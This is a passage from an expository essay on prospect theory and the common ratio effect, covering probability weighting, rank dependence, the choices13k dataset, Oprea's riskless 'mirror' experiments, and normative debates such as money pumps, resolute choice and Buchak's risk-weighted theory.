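If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which bends the curve into an inverted S. For gains it gives these weights:

| Probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 0.712 | 0.793 | 0.912 |

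People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tversky and Kahneman again explain this pattern by diminishing sensitivity. A change in probability matters most near impossibility or certainty and least in the middle. They recommend the formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%, because people may either greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it.

For a lottery with a single prize, the final number is the weight times the value, w(p)·v(x). The four lotteries come out as follows:

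| Lottery | Value of the prize | Weight | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1 | 1,148 |
| B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.607 | 898 |
| C: 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,148 | 0.291 | 334 |
| D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.261 | 386 |

The theory therefore predicts A and D, the common ratio effect. The smaller prize is worth 0.776 times as much as the larger one, so a person takes the riskier lottery only if its weight is more than 0.776 times the weight of the safer one. In both choices, the riskier lottery's true probability of winning is 0.8 times that of the safer one. Weighting changes this ratio to 0.607 in the first choice, where the safer option is certain, and to 0.897 in the second. An expected utility agent with the same value function would take B and D, so the theory predicts A over B only because of the weights.

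The same arithmetic reproduces two results from the section on framing. When the 3,000 and 4,000 are losses, the sure loss has a value of −2,583 and the gamble −2,225, so the theory predicts the gamble, which 92% of participants preferred. In the problem with the two bonuses, a sure gain of 500 has a value of 237 and the gamble 184, so the theory predicts the sure gain. When the options are described as losses, the sure loss of 500 has a value of −534 and the gamble −446, so it predicts the gamble. The majority of participants also chose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

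Comparing values alone predicts that everyone makes the same choice. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) also uses a version that predicts the share of people who choose each option, by applying the logistic model of error to the difference in value. If the size of the errors is set so that 80% of people take A, this version predicts that 57% take D in the second choice. That is between the 65% found in 1979 and the nearly even split in the 19-country replication.

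### Dominated lotteries and the weighting of ranks

The 1979 theory converted each probability into a weight separately, which causes trouble once a lottery has two different prizes. Consider a choice between these two:

- a 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing
- a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, otherwise nothing

The second lottery splits the first's 10% chance of winning into two 5% chances, one of which pays a dollar less, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. With the 1992 functions and separate weights, however, the first lottery scores 0.186 × 57.5, or 10.7, and the second scores 0.132 × 57.5 + 0.132 × 57.0, or 15.1. The second scores higher because two 5% chances have a combined weight of 0.263, compared with 0.186 for a single 10% chance.

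Kahneman and Tversky saw the problem and assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before valuing the rest. Most economists found this fix unsatisfactory, according to *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020). The problem grows with the number of outcomes. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) describes a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes, each just above 1 and each with a 1% chance. Weighting each prize's probability separately gives the lottery a certainty equivalent of 6.9, more than six times its best prize.

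The economist John Quiggin proposed a repair in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted it ten years later. The person ranks the possible gains from best to worst and applies w to the chance of doing *at least* that well. An outcome's weight is then

w(chance of this outcome or better) − w(chance of something better).

In the second lottery above, the $100 still has a weight of 0.132, but the $99 now has only w(10%) − w(5%), or about 0.055. The two weights add up to 0.186, the weight of the 10% chance in the first lottery. The second lottery's score falls to 10.69, just below the first lottery's 10.72. Economists call this rank dependence because an outcome's weight now depends on its rank among the others. For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome, and the weights come from the weighting function for losses.

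Kahneman and Tversky's common consequence problem shows how ranks matter when a lottery has three outcomes. The theory breaks option B down like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 33% | w(33%) = 0.334 | 978 |
| 2,400 | 66% | w(99%) − w(33%) = 0.577 | 943 |
| Nothing | 1% | 1 − w(99%) = 0.088 | 0 |

B scores 871, less than the 943 for a sure 2,400 (A). In the second choice, a 34% chance of 2,400 (C) scores 320 and a 33% chance of 2,500 (D) scores 327. The theory again predicts A and D. The one percentage point that separates the options has a weight of 0.088 between 99% and certainty, but only 0.005 between 33% and 34%. The 0.088 comes from the region where Tversky and Kahneman advised against trusting the formula.

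Tversky and Kahneman concede that the repair leaves the cumulative version unable to explain why people sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see.

### The fourfold pattern

The weighting and value functions together make a prediction about when people seek risk. Take a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its certainty equivalent c satisfies v(c) = w(p)·v(x), which gives

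c = x · w(p)^(1/α).

The person likes the gamble better than its expected value, px, whenever w(p) is greater than p^α. With the 1992 medians this holds for gains up to a probability of about 24%. Beyond that point the weight is too low and the person becomes risk averse. For losses, λ cancels out and the same formula applies with γ = 0.69, but a larger c now means a worse lottery, so the two attitudes change places. The result is the fourfold pattern:

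- risk seeking for unlikely gains, as with lottery tickets
- risk aversion for likely gains
- risk aversion for unlikely losses, as with insurance
- risk seeking for likely losses

Tversky and Kahneman tested it by having their participants choose between a lottery and seven sure amounts, then between the lottery and seven more closely spaced amounts. This table shows the median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning or losing $100, next to the amounts that the formula gives:

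| Chance of the $100 | Expected value | Gain: participants | Gain: formula | Loss: participants | Loss: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±5 | 14 | 10 | −8 | −8 |
| 25% | ±25 | 25 | 25 | −23.5 | −25 |
| 50% | ±50 | 36 | 37 | −42 | −41 |
| 75% | ±75 | 52 | 53 | −63 | −59 |
| 95% | ±95 | 78 | 77 | −84 | −83 |

The fit is close, although Tversky and Kahneman chose the parameters to match these same participants. Averages alone could not show whether individuals follow the pattern, but 22 of the 25 participants showed all four parts of it. Participants' caution about likely gains barely predicted their caution about unlikely losses, so the pattern does not come from a general taste for risk.

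Prospect theory fits worse for bets that mix gains and losses. To accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100, the typical participant wanted a possible gain of $202, but the median parameters imply about $274. Each parameter's median was taken separately, so together the medians may not describe any actual participant.

### How far the parameters vary

Researchers have estimated the same functions many times since 1992. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They left out loss aversion, which has its own meta-analysis. To compare studies, they used a weighting function with two parameters:

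w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ)

γ measures sensitivity to probability, as before, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. The average γ was 0.68. The average δ was 0.98, so people showed little overall optimism or pessimism. The average exponent for gains was 0.67, which makes the value function more strongly curved than in 1992. With these averages, the theory still predicts choices A and D in the running example.

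Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% chance that a new study would find γ below 1, and so an inverted S. The exact value of γ is much harder to predict. The middle half of the published estimates of γ runs from 0.55 to 0.83, and the middle half of the curvature estimates corresponds to exponents from 0.49 to about 0.92. These differences can change a prediction. With δ at 1, a group with an exponent of 0.49 and a γ of 0.83 would choose A and C, so it would not show the common ratio effect in this problem even though it distorts probabilities.

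Characteristics of the studies explained about half of the variation in curvature but only about a fifth of the variation in γ and in δ. The most informative characteristic was the method of measurement. Studies that used lists of sure amounts found exponents about 0.25 higher and a sensitivity about 0.17 lower than studies that used simple choices between two lotteries. Imai and colleagues warn that other features of the studies may explain part of this difference, though they cite an experiment that supports the view that the method causes it. If the method does change the answer, prospect theory cannot explain why, because it assigns a lottery the same value however an experimenter asks about it. A single published set of parameters is therefore a weak basis for describing how people choose, including when researchers compare it with parameters fitted to a language model's choices.

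Prospect theory often fits a single dataset very well. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) measures its completeness, meaning how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess the theory achieves. A version with three parameters achieved 95% for the average certainty equivalents of 25 two-outcome lotteries. A score that high could mean that the theory is right, or that it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) tested this on the same lotteries, using 4,459 answers from 179 participants. A version with two parameters was nearly as complete as the full model and ruled out far more patterns that people might have shown but didn't. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain the good fit, at least for lotteries this simple.

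### Does the rank of an outcome matter?

More than 80% of the tasks behind the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected use lotteries with only two outcomes. The 1979 and 1992 theories coincide on such lotteries when both outcomes are gains or one of them is zero, so decades of good fits say little about rank dependence. Bernheim and Sprenger tested it directly with lotteries like this one:

- a 40% chance of X
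- a 30% chance of $24
- a 30% chance of $18

The experimenters raised the $24 by $5 and found how far the $18 had to fall before the participant was indifferent between the old lottery and the new one. The more weight a person gives the $24, the larger the cut in the $18 they will accept. The experimenters then changed X. When X is $34, the $24 is the middle outcome, and when X is $21, it is the best. This change makes no difference to the cut under expected utility theory or separate weighting, but it makes a large difference under cumulative prospect theory, where the weight of the $24 depends on its rank. With the 1992 parameters, that weight is w(30%) = 0.318 when the $24 is the best outcome and w(70%) − w(40%) = 0.164 when it is the middle one.

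Bernheim and Sprenger fitted cumulative prospect theory to conventional tasks and predicted that moving X above the $24 would shrink the cut by 22% to 46%, depending on the probabilities. The observed changes were between −3% and +3%, and the data ruled out any change in weights of more than 7%. When the experimenters held the ranks fixed and changed the probabilities, the participants' answers implied a clearly curved weighting function. This is evidence against almost linear weighting, which could have reconciled the theory with the small changes.

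Going back to separate weights doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger replaced one prize with two nearly equal prizes, each with half the original probability. Separate weighting predicts that people will value the split lottery more, as in the $100 and $99 example, while rank dependence predicts almost no change. Participants valued it markedly less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes because such lotteries are harder to understand, and that the certainty effect is a special case of this dislike.

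Wakker, a leading developer of rank-dependent theories, disputes almost every part of this. He argues that changes of about $5 are too small to engage people's real preferences in a complicated task, and that the layout encouraged participants to cross out the shared X without thinking. His earlier experiment with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg used changes of at least €20 and mostly supported rank dependence, but found some violations. On splitting, he counts nine papers in which people mostly preferred the split version, three in which they mostly avoided it and five with mixed results. He also objects that the separate-weights formula differs slightly from the 1979 theory, which had a different rule for lotteries that can pay only gains.

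Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, had already tried to address the main procedural objections. They ran seven new versions with about 700 online participants. They trained people on the probabilities, reduced the number of decisions to nine in most versions, raised the payoffs up to sixteenfold and added tasks with no shared outcome that participants could ignore. Across all versions, moving X changed the average cut by no more than about 3%.

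Wakker replies that large changes in payoffs give people a reason to think carefully, and that most of these versions enlarged the payoffs but not the changes. He points to one version, with real payments and a $20 change, as a possible sign of rank dependence. The cut changed by about 15% in that version, but it grew when X moved above the middle prize, where the usual weighting function predicts that it will shrink. A version with an $80 change in imaginary money showed almost no effect. The evidence that people's weights depend on rank in these tasks is therefore weak. Rank dependence is still useful because it stops the theory from ranking dominated lotteries first. Wakker has listed 59 published violations of prospect theory but sees no better replacement.

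### Ten thousand random choices

Experimenters usually select problems to expose a particular effect. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues instead analysed 9,831 problems from choices13k, which covers a far wider range than any earlier dataset. A computer generated the full collection of 13,006 pairs of gambles, and an average of 16 online workers answered each one (*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, 2019). A typical problem offers a choice between a 95% chance of $26 with a 5% chance of losing $1, and a 95% chance of $21 with a 5% chance of $23 (*SimBench*, 2025).

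Peterson and colleagues did not settle on formulas for the value and weighting functions in advance. They trained neural networks, flexible programs that learn a function from examples, but built each network so that it had to obey one theory's structure. One network could learn any utility function but had to multiply utilities by the true probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. Another could also learn any weighting function. The researchers trained each network on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. This table shows how often each one predicted the majority choice:

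| Model | What it may learn | Correct majority predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, separate weights | Also a weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each function, and when to use them | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

Adding a weighting function improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The two theories pick the same option on most random pairs, so this small gain is consistent with the large effects in the classic problems. The learned curve overweighted unlikely outcomes much less than the usual estimates do, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to the wider range of problems. None of the models could have reached 100%, because with 16 people per problem the majority choice is often due to chance.

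The unrestricted network did better because it could use information about both gambles at once. In expected utility theory and prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. When Peterson and colleagues let the value of each outcome depend on the outcomes of the other gamble, the predictions improved a lot. Letting the weights also depend on the other gamble's probabilities improved them only a little more.

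The mixture of theories makes this finding interpretable. It learned two utility functions, one symmetric and one loss averse, and two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. For each problem, it blends them according to features such as the best outcome, the worst outcome and how widely the outcomes vary. If one gamble dominates the other, it skips this calculation and predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. Prospect theory and expected utility theory then describe how people treat different problems.

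*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) later reached a similar result by a different method, using a program to search for short formulas that fit the choices13k data. The program rediscovered both expected utility theory and prospect theory, but its best formula also compared the two gambles directly and counted only the advantage of one over the other.

The dataset also bears on the dispute over ranks. With as little data as earlier researchers had, the cumulative version predicted better than separate weights, but with the full dataset separate weights predicted slightly better. Wakker accepts that separate weights can do as well for lotteries with up to about four outcomes, but objects to them for lotteries with more.

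The accuracy figures apply to small gambles among online workers and may not carry over to large or real losses. The workers received 10% of one gamble's payoff as a bonus, and a negative payoff meant no bonus, so they could not lose their own money. The use of feedback in some blocks also limits what the experiment can show, because feedback has brought people's choices closer to expected value in other experiments.

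### Rival theories

Peterson and colleagues also compared prospect theory with 21 other well-known theories, and none predicted better. Several of them explain the Allais paradox too, so they can only be told apart where their predictions differ. (The upside-potential model described earlier differs over mixtures of lotteries.)

Regret theory assumes that people compare what they receive with what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances. If both options pay the same amount in some event, that event gives no cause for regret, so changing the shared amount should not affect the choice. Regret theory can still produce the Allais pattern when people treat the two lotteries as separate draws, but it predicts that the pattern will disappear when the same draw determines both payoffs.

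Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 156 money managers, who chose between bets on the change in the Dow Jones stock index by the next day:

| Bet | Change below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| B | $25,000 | 0 | $75,000 |
| C | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| D | 0 | 0 | $75,000 |

In the first choice 68% took A, in the second 77% took D, and 53% chose both A and D. A similar test of Stanford students, based on a football match, gave the same result. Unlike regret theory, cumulative prospect theory allows this pattern, because the middle column makes the outcome certain in A but not in C.

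In 2012, Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed salience theory, which holds that people give extra weight to the circumstances in which two options' payoffs contrast most. It predicts that a choice can change when an experimenter rearranges which payoffs occur together, even if each lottery keeps the same outcomes and probabilities. Prospect theory predicts no such change, because it values each lottery separately. The money managers' choices are also hard to explain with salience theory, since an event in which both bets pay the same has no contrast and should not affect the choice. But the theory's central idea, that an option's value depends on the alternative, agrees with the strongest finding from choices13k.

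In Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, people compare an outcome with what they expected from the same lottery. For lotteries with two outcomes, Imai and colleagues treat the theory as a weighting function with γ fixed at 1, so only δ can vary. An agent with δ = 0.5 and a linear value function chooses A and D, so the theory can produce the common ratio effect. But a δ below 1 lowers the weight of every chance of winning, even a small one, so a disappointment-averse agent never pays more than the expected value for a long shot unless its value function curves upwards. The participants in the 1992 study usually valued long shots at more than their expected value. For example, they valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, when its expected value is $5.

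## Whether the departures are preferences or mistakes

A machine that chooses A and D for a person may be serving them well if the person's own choice of A and D expresses what they care about, but it has a defect if it copies a slip the person would want corrected. Reliable human data can't settle which it is, because people can make the same mistake consistently. The response-time experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues indicates that many people's choices of A and D are not just random error, but those choices could still rest on a misunderstanding.

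In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) define a choice as improvable if a planner with the same information, who knew what the person wanted and could calculate perfectly, would choose differently. Someone who takes a sensible shortcut to save effort may be making no mistake, but their choice is still improvable. A machine that can do the calculation with almost no effort has little reason to take the same shortcut.

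### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter would pay out the contents of one box chosen at random, so the set was a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a mirror, the experimenter would pay the average of all 100 boxes, so the same set paid $22.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect what a mirror is worth, and anyone who values this one at anything other than $22.50 is giving up money.

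In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Both sets of valuations showed prospect theory's fourfold pattern, which was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors, although accepting one at the relevant prices could not lead to a loss. For example, the mirror of an even chance of losing $10 or winning $14 pays $2 for certain, and a participant with a measured λ of 1.5 turns it down.

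People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. If attitudes to risk were the whole cause, people would show the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did so. Oprea concludes that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing anything split into parts. Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the main obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 changed little. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of thinking the problem through and settle for a rough impression.

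Oprea denies only that people's valuations of lotteries reliably reveal their attitudes to risk, not that they have such attitudes. One of the additional experiments, in which university students played for five times the usual stakes, leaves more room for these attitudes. The fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

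Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn explains their findings on the blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who answered all eight correctly, the median participant valued mirrors at or near the amount the mirrors paid out, and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

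Other answers also suggest confusion. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who had answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% gave such valuations.

Careless answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. Suppose 70% of people value every mirror correctly and 30% pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The average valuation will be $5.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $19.50 for one worth $22.50. These averages look like the result of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, even though no one weighted any probabilities. The median valuations will still be correct.

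In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responds that the critics made two changes at once: they dropped three-quarters of the participants and switched from means to medians. When means are used, the participants who made no comprehension errors still misvalued the mirrors in the direction of prospect theory in every task. About three-quarters of all deviations were in that direction, whether or not the other participants are included. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them.

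The two statistics are compatible. The typical participant who passed every question valued mirrors about correctly, and those who didn't mostly erred in one direction. But that direction is weak evidence of a shared way of thinking, because random answers would mostly err the same way. On a scale from $0 to $25, a random answer is too high 90% of the time for a mirror worth $2.50 and 75% of the time for one worth $6.25. At the other end of the scale, random answers are too low equally often. Random answers would therefore put about 83% of errors in the predicted direction for the four gain tasks, more than the three-quarters Oprea reports across all tasks.

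Oprea relies more on the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, which persists among participants who made no comprehension errors. Simonsohn replies that people who answer carelessly will do so in both tasks, which by itself produces a correlation. Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the share choosing each option towards 50% and cannot create a majority. In an experiment of this kind by Wu, people gambled more on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors closely matched choices between lotteries, so this method has also given conflicting results.

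*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepts that riskless options can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". They derived the patterns from general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to, and did not confine them to risk. They would therefore have expected the same patterns in riskless choices.

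Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "preference". Economists usually apply the word to any regular pattern of choice, whereas Oprea reserves it for what is good for a person by that person's own standards. Oprea and Wakker both think that policymakers should not treat probability weighting as something to respect. But their agreement concerns the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and Oprea did not test whether people choose A and D.

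### Uncertainty about one's own valuation

Some researchers trace these patterns to imprecise thinking that people are partly aware of. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people for the certainty equivalent of a lottery, then asked how sure they were that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around their answer. People expressed some doubt in more than 80% of decisions. The more doubt they expressed, the less their valuations responded to the probabilities. When they expressed none, the median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting.

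In the underlying model, a person has only a noisy impression of the right answer and corrects for the noise by moving towards some middling default:

stated value = k × right answer + (1 − k) × default

With k = 0.8 and a default of $12.50, a lottery worth $2.50 is valued at $4.50 and one worth $22.50 at $20.50. A harder problem makes the impression noisier and lowers k. Enke and Graeber tested this by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or by adding extra stages to the lotteries. Both changes increased people's doubt and made their valuations even less responsive. Prospect theory with a fixed weighting function does not predict this, because rewriting a probability does not change its value.

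A related account starts from how people perceive numbers. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people how much they would pay for various lotteries and found the fourfold pattern. The results also departed from prospect theory's usual formula, under which a prize ten times as large should make a one-prize lottery worth ten times as much. The share of the prize that people would pay changed with the size of the prize, in some cases enough to turn risk aversion into risk seeking. Khaw and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people represent quantities imprecisely and bid as well as they can given that imprecision.

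On this view, the bias is neither a preference for risk nor simple carelessness. Oprea and Woodford (2026) note in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* that such biases may be the best response available to a brain that represents information imprecisely. That would justify the bias only for an agent with the same limitation. A machine that can work with the exact numbers has no such imprecision to correct for, although the statistics of the numbers in its training text could bias it in other ways.

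### Do people correct themselves?

Another way to identify a mistake is to point it out and see whether the person changes their mind. Leonard Savage, whose axioms include the sure-thing principle, violated it when Allais gave him a set of choices at a conference in Paris in 1952. On reflection, Savage decided he had made an error and changed his answers.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's first problem with imaginary money. People who violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and the others read Allais's argument for choosing A and D. When everyone chose again, A and D was still the most common pair of choices.

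A modern rerun used real money with 147 volunteers at a German university. In their first answers, 59% obeyed independence, and the rest split fairly evenly between A and D and the reverse pattern, B and C. After the volunteers heard the case against their own first answers, about the same share obeyed independence, but the violations now mostly followed the typical Allais pattern, with 50 people choosing A and D and only 11 choosing B and C.

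Allais's argument and the argument for independence each persuaded a large minority, and neither clearly won. After reading Allais's argument, 31 of the 87 people who had started with consistent choices, or 36%, switched to A and D. Only 16 people moved in the opposite direction, but fewer people had started with A and D. The published counts imply that there were between 33 and 42 of them, so the argument for independence persuaded between 38% and 48%. People who had chosen B and C were easier to correct, perhaps because nobody offers a comparable argument for that pattern.

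In a 2022 study, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which general rules they would like their choices to follow, then had them choose between lotteries, and finally showed them any conflicts between the two. Most people (83%) wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but three-quarters of them went on to violate it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mainly errors. People were indeed twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule, but many were willing to tolerate the inconsistency.

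The difference between the two designs may explain some of the disagreement. A general rule sounds reasonable when nothing is at stake, but Slovic and Tversky's participants saw what they would give up by following it in a particular problem. A person can sincerely accept the rule in the abstract and still want 3,000 for certain.

### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices: checking whether people understood the options, asking how confident they were, and using Oprea's method of looking for the same pattern where it must be an error. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, or between the same two amounts with the chance of receiving each divided by five. The sure amount was always $1 above or below the gamble's expected value. Riskless versions of these problems replaced the gamble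 with a certain payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30.

Some participants filled in the probability and payment for each outcome before they chose, as a check on their understanding. Those who got this right were more likely to take the sure amount than those who got it wrong (75% against 67%). They also showed a larger common ratio effect, measured as the drop in safe choices after the chances shrank (15 percentage points against 8). Simple misreading of the lotteries therefore doesn't explain the effect. However, in the riskless problems, the check failed to flag about a quarter of the choices in which people took the smaller payment.

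The common ratio effect was 19 points among choices that people rated 50 or higher on a 100-point confidence scale, but it reversed to minus 15 points among choices they rated lower. If low confidence indicates a mistake, the mistake is *failing* to show the effect. This is hard to reconcile with Enke and Graeber's finding that confident people show little probability weighting when they value lotteries, because prospect theory explains the common ratio effect by such weighting.

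Oprea's method pointed the other way, at least at first. The table shows the common ratio effect in percentage points, with the riskless versions of the same problems alongside:

| Version of the experiment | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants described the options after all their choices | 17 | 14 |
| Participants described the options before each choice | 15 | 6 |
| A reminder said that the riskless problems involved no risk | 14 | 8 |
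| Layout close to Oprea's | 14 | 4 |
| Layout close to Oprea's, with a similar reminder | 10 | 2 |

In the first row, the effect is almost as large when one option simply pays more, but much of this match seems to come from people applying their usual attitude to risk where there was none. The match is therefore weaker evidence that the effect is an error. In the other rows, measures that made the absence of risk clearer reduced the riskless effect much more than the risky one. In the second version, the riskless effect was 23 points when people's own descriptions showed that they had mistaken a riskless problem for a risky one, and only 4 points otherwise.

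Bernheim and colleagues also question what low confidence means. When they asked people to explain their low confidence, the leading reason for half of the risky choices was not knowing what the chosen option would pay. That describes the lottery and not the quality of the decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the exercise with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where people ranked this reason highest, they said that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which lottery they preferred.

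Enke and Graeber also object that researchers never proposed confidence as a general detector of mistakes. They suggest that many of these patterns reflect imperfect information. A person who does not know exactly how much they dislike risk may still make the best choice they can. A planner with the same information could not improve on that choice, but it would not reveal a settled preference either.

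These experiments support different verdicts on different departures. The case for error is strongest for probability weighting and loss aversion in stated valuations, although confusion in the experiments has made that case look stronger than it is. The best evidence indicates that the common ratio effect persists when people understand the options, but experiments alone cannot establish whether people *ought* to choose that way.

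### How to exploit someone who picks A and D

The standard argument that they ought not to is a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive to the agent but together leave them worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and D to C, and holds C in two stages. A draw has a 25% chance of success, and success pays 3,000 for certain. The trades go as follows:

1. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the 3,000 with lottery B for a fee of 10. The agent would then have a 25% chance of playing B, which is D. They prefer D to C, so they pay.
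2. If the draw fails, the agent wins nothing and has lost 10.
3. If it succeeds, the agent holds B. The trader offers to replace it with A for another 10, and the agent, who prefers A to B, pays again.

An agent who refused both trades would have 3,000 after a successful draw and nothing after a failed one. The agent who trades has 2,980 or minus 10, and so is worse off either way. The argument doesn't need an unusually strong preference for D over C. With the median parameters of prospect theory, the fee of 10 lowers D's value only from 386 to about 373, still well above C's 334.

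An agent who looks ahead can avoid this trap. They foresee that they will trade B back for A, so the first trade would only get them C again at a cost, and they refuse it. But foresight exposes them to another trap. Suppose a successful draw now gives the agent a free choice between A and B. They know they will choose A, so their position amounts to C, and they would rather have D. The trader offers to remove A from the later choice for a fee of 10, and the agent pays, even though they could have had D for free by choosing B.

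An agent who satisfies independence never faces this problem, because they want the same thing before and after the draw. But the argument depends on how the agent sees the stages. In Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage problem, most people favoured the sure prize even before the first stage, so they would probably refuse the first trade if they saw it laid out in stages. To exploit them, the trader would have to describe C and D as plain 25% and 20% chances and reveal the stages later. Their sensitivity to descriptions is what would let the trader exploit them, and it is harder to defend than a preference for A and D.

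### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can be resolute. A resolute agent decides at the start that D is the best plan, and if the draw succeeds, it chooses B because that was the plan. It pays the trader nothing in either trap and gets the lottery it wanted.

The difficulty comes after a successful draw. The agent can now have 3,000 for certain, which they would readily take if they met the same choice fresh. Critics ask why the chance of a failed draw should stop them once it has passed. The economist Mark Machina answers that risks an agent has already run can still matter to them. On this view, an agent who has come through a 75% chance of nothing prefers B at that point and needs no self-command to choose it. A drawback is that two agents with the same tastes and the same options may rightly choose differently because of what might have happened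 earlier.

Whether this is a serious drawback depends on why one thinks independence should hold. The argument for the axiom was that a choice should depend only on what it can affect. Someone who already rejects that principle when choosing between D and C has no obvious reason to accept it halfway through a plan.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak, in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, argues that expected utility theory leaves out something that a rational agent may care about. Besides how much they want each outcome and how likely they think it is, the agent has to decide how far the chance of doing well makes up for the risk of doing badly. Her theory represents this with a risk function r, which rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. For a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, with the utility of nothing at zero, the value is

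r(p) · u(x).

One suitable function is r(p) = p/(2 − p), which gives every chance of winning short of certainty less weight than its probability. If utility equals money, the four lotteries come out like this:

| Lottery | Probability of winning | r(p) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 3,000 |
| B | 80% | 0.667 | 2,667 |
| C | 25% | 0.143 | 429 |
| D | 20% | 0.111 | 444 |

The agent chooses A and D, and every extra unit of money matters to them as much as the last. The mathematics is the same as in rank-dependent theories such as cumulative prospect theory, but the interpretation differs. Buchak's agent judges the 80% chance correctly but gives it less weight because they care especially about how things turn out if they are unlucky.

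This makes choosing A and D look like a considered policy, but an agent who follows it can still be money-pumped. An agent with this risk function prefers D before the draw and A after it, like any other agent who violates independence. Buchak's defence therefore requires either resolute choice or an argument that it is sometimes reasonable for someone who cares about risk to pay to bind their later choices. It also covers only people whose attitude to risk is stable. Someone who chooses A and D under one description of the gambles and A and C under another isn't following any single risk function.

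### Caring about what might have been

The remaining defence is to keep expected utility theory and redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed 3,000 may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery one would probably have lost anyway. If so, "nothing" in B and "nothing" in D are different outcomes, and independence does not apply to the pair as originally described.

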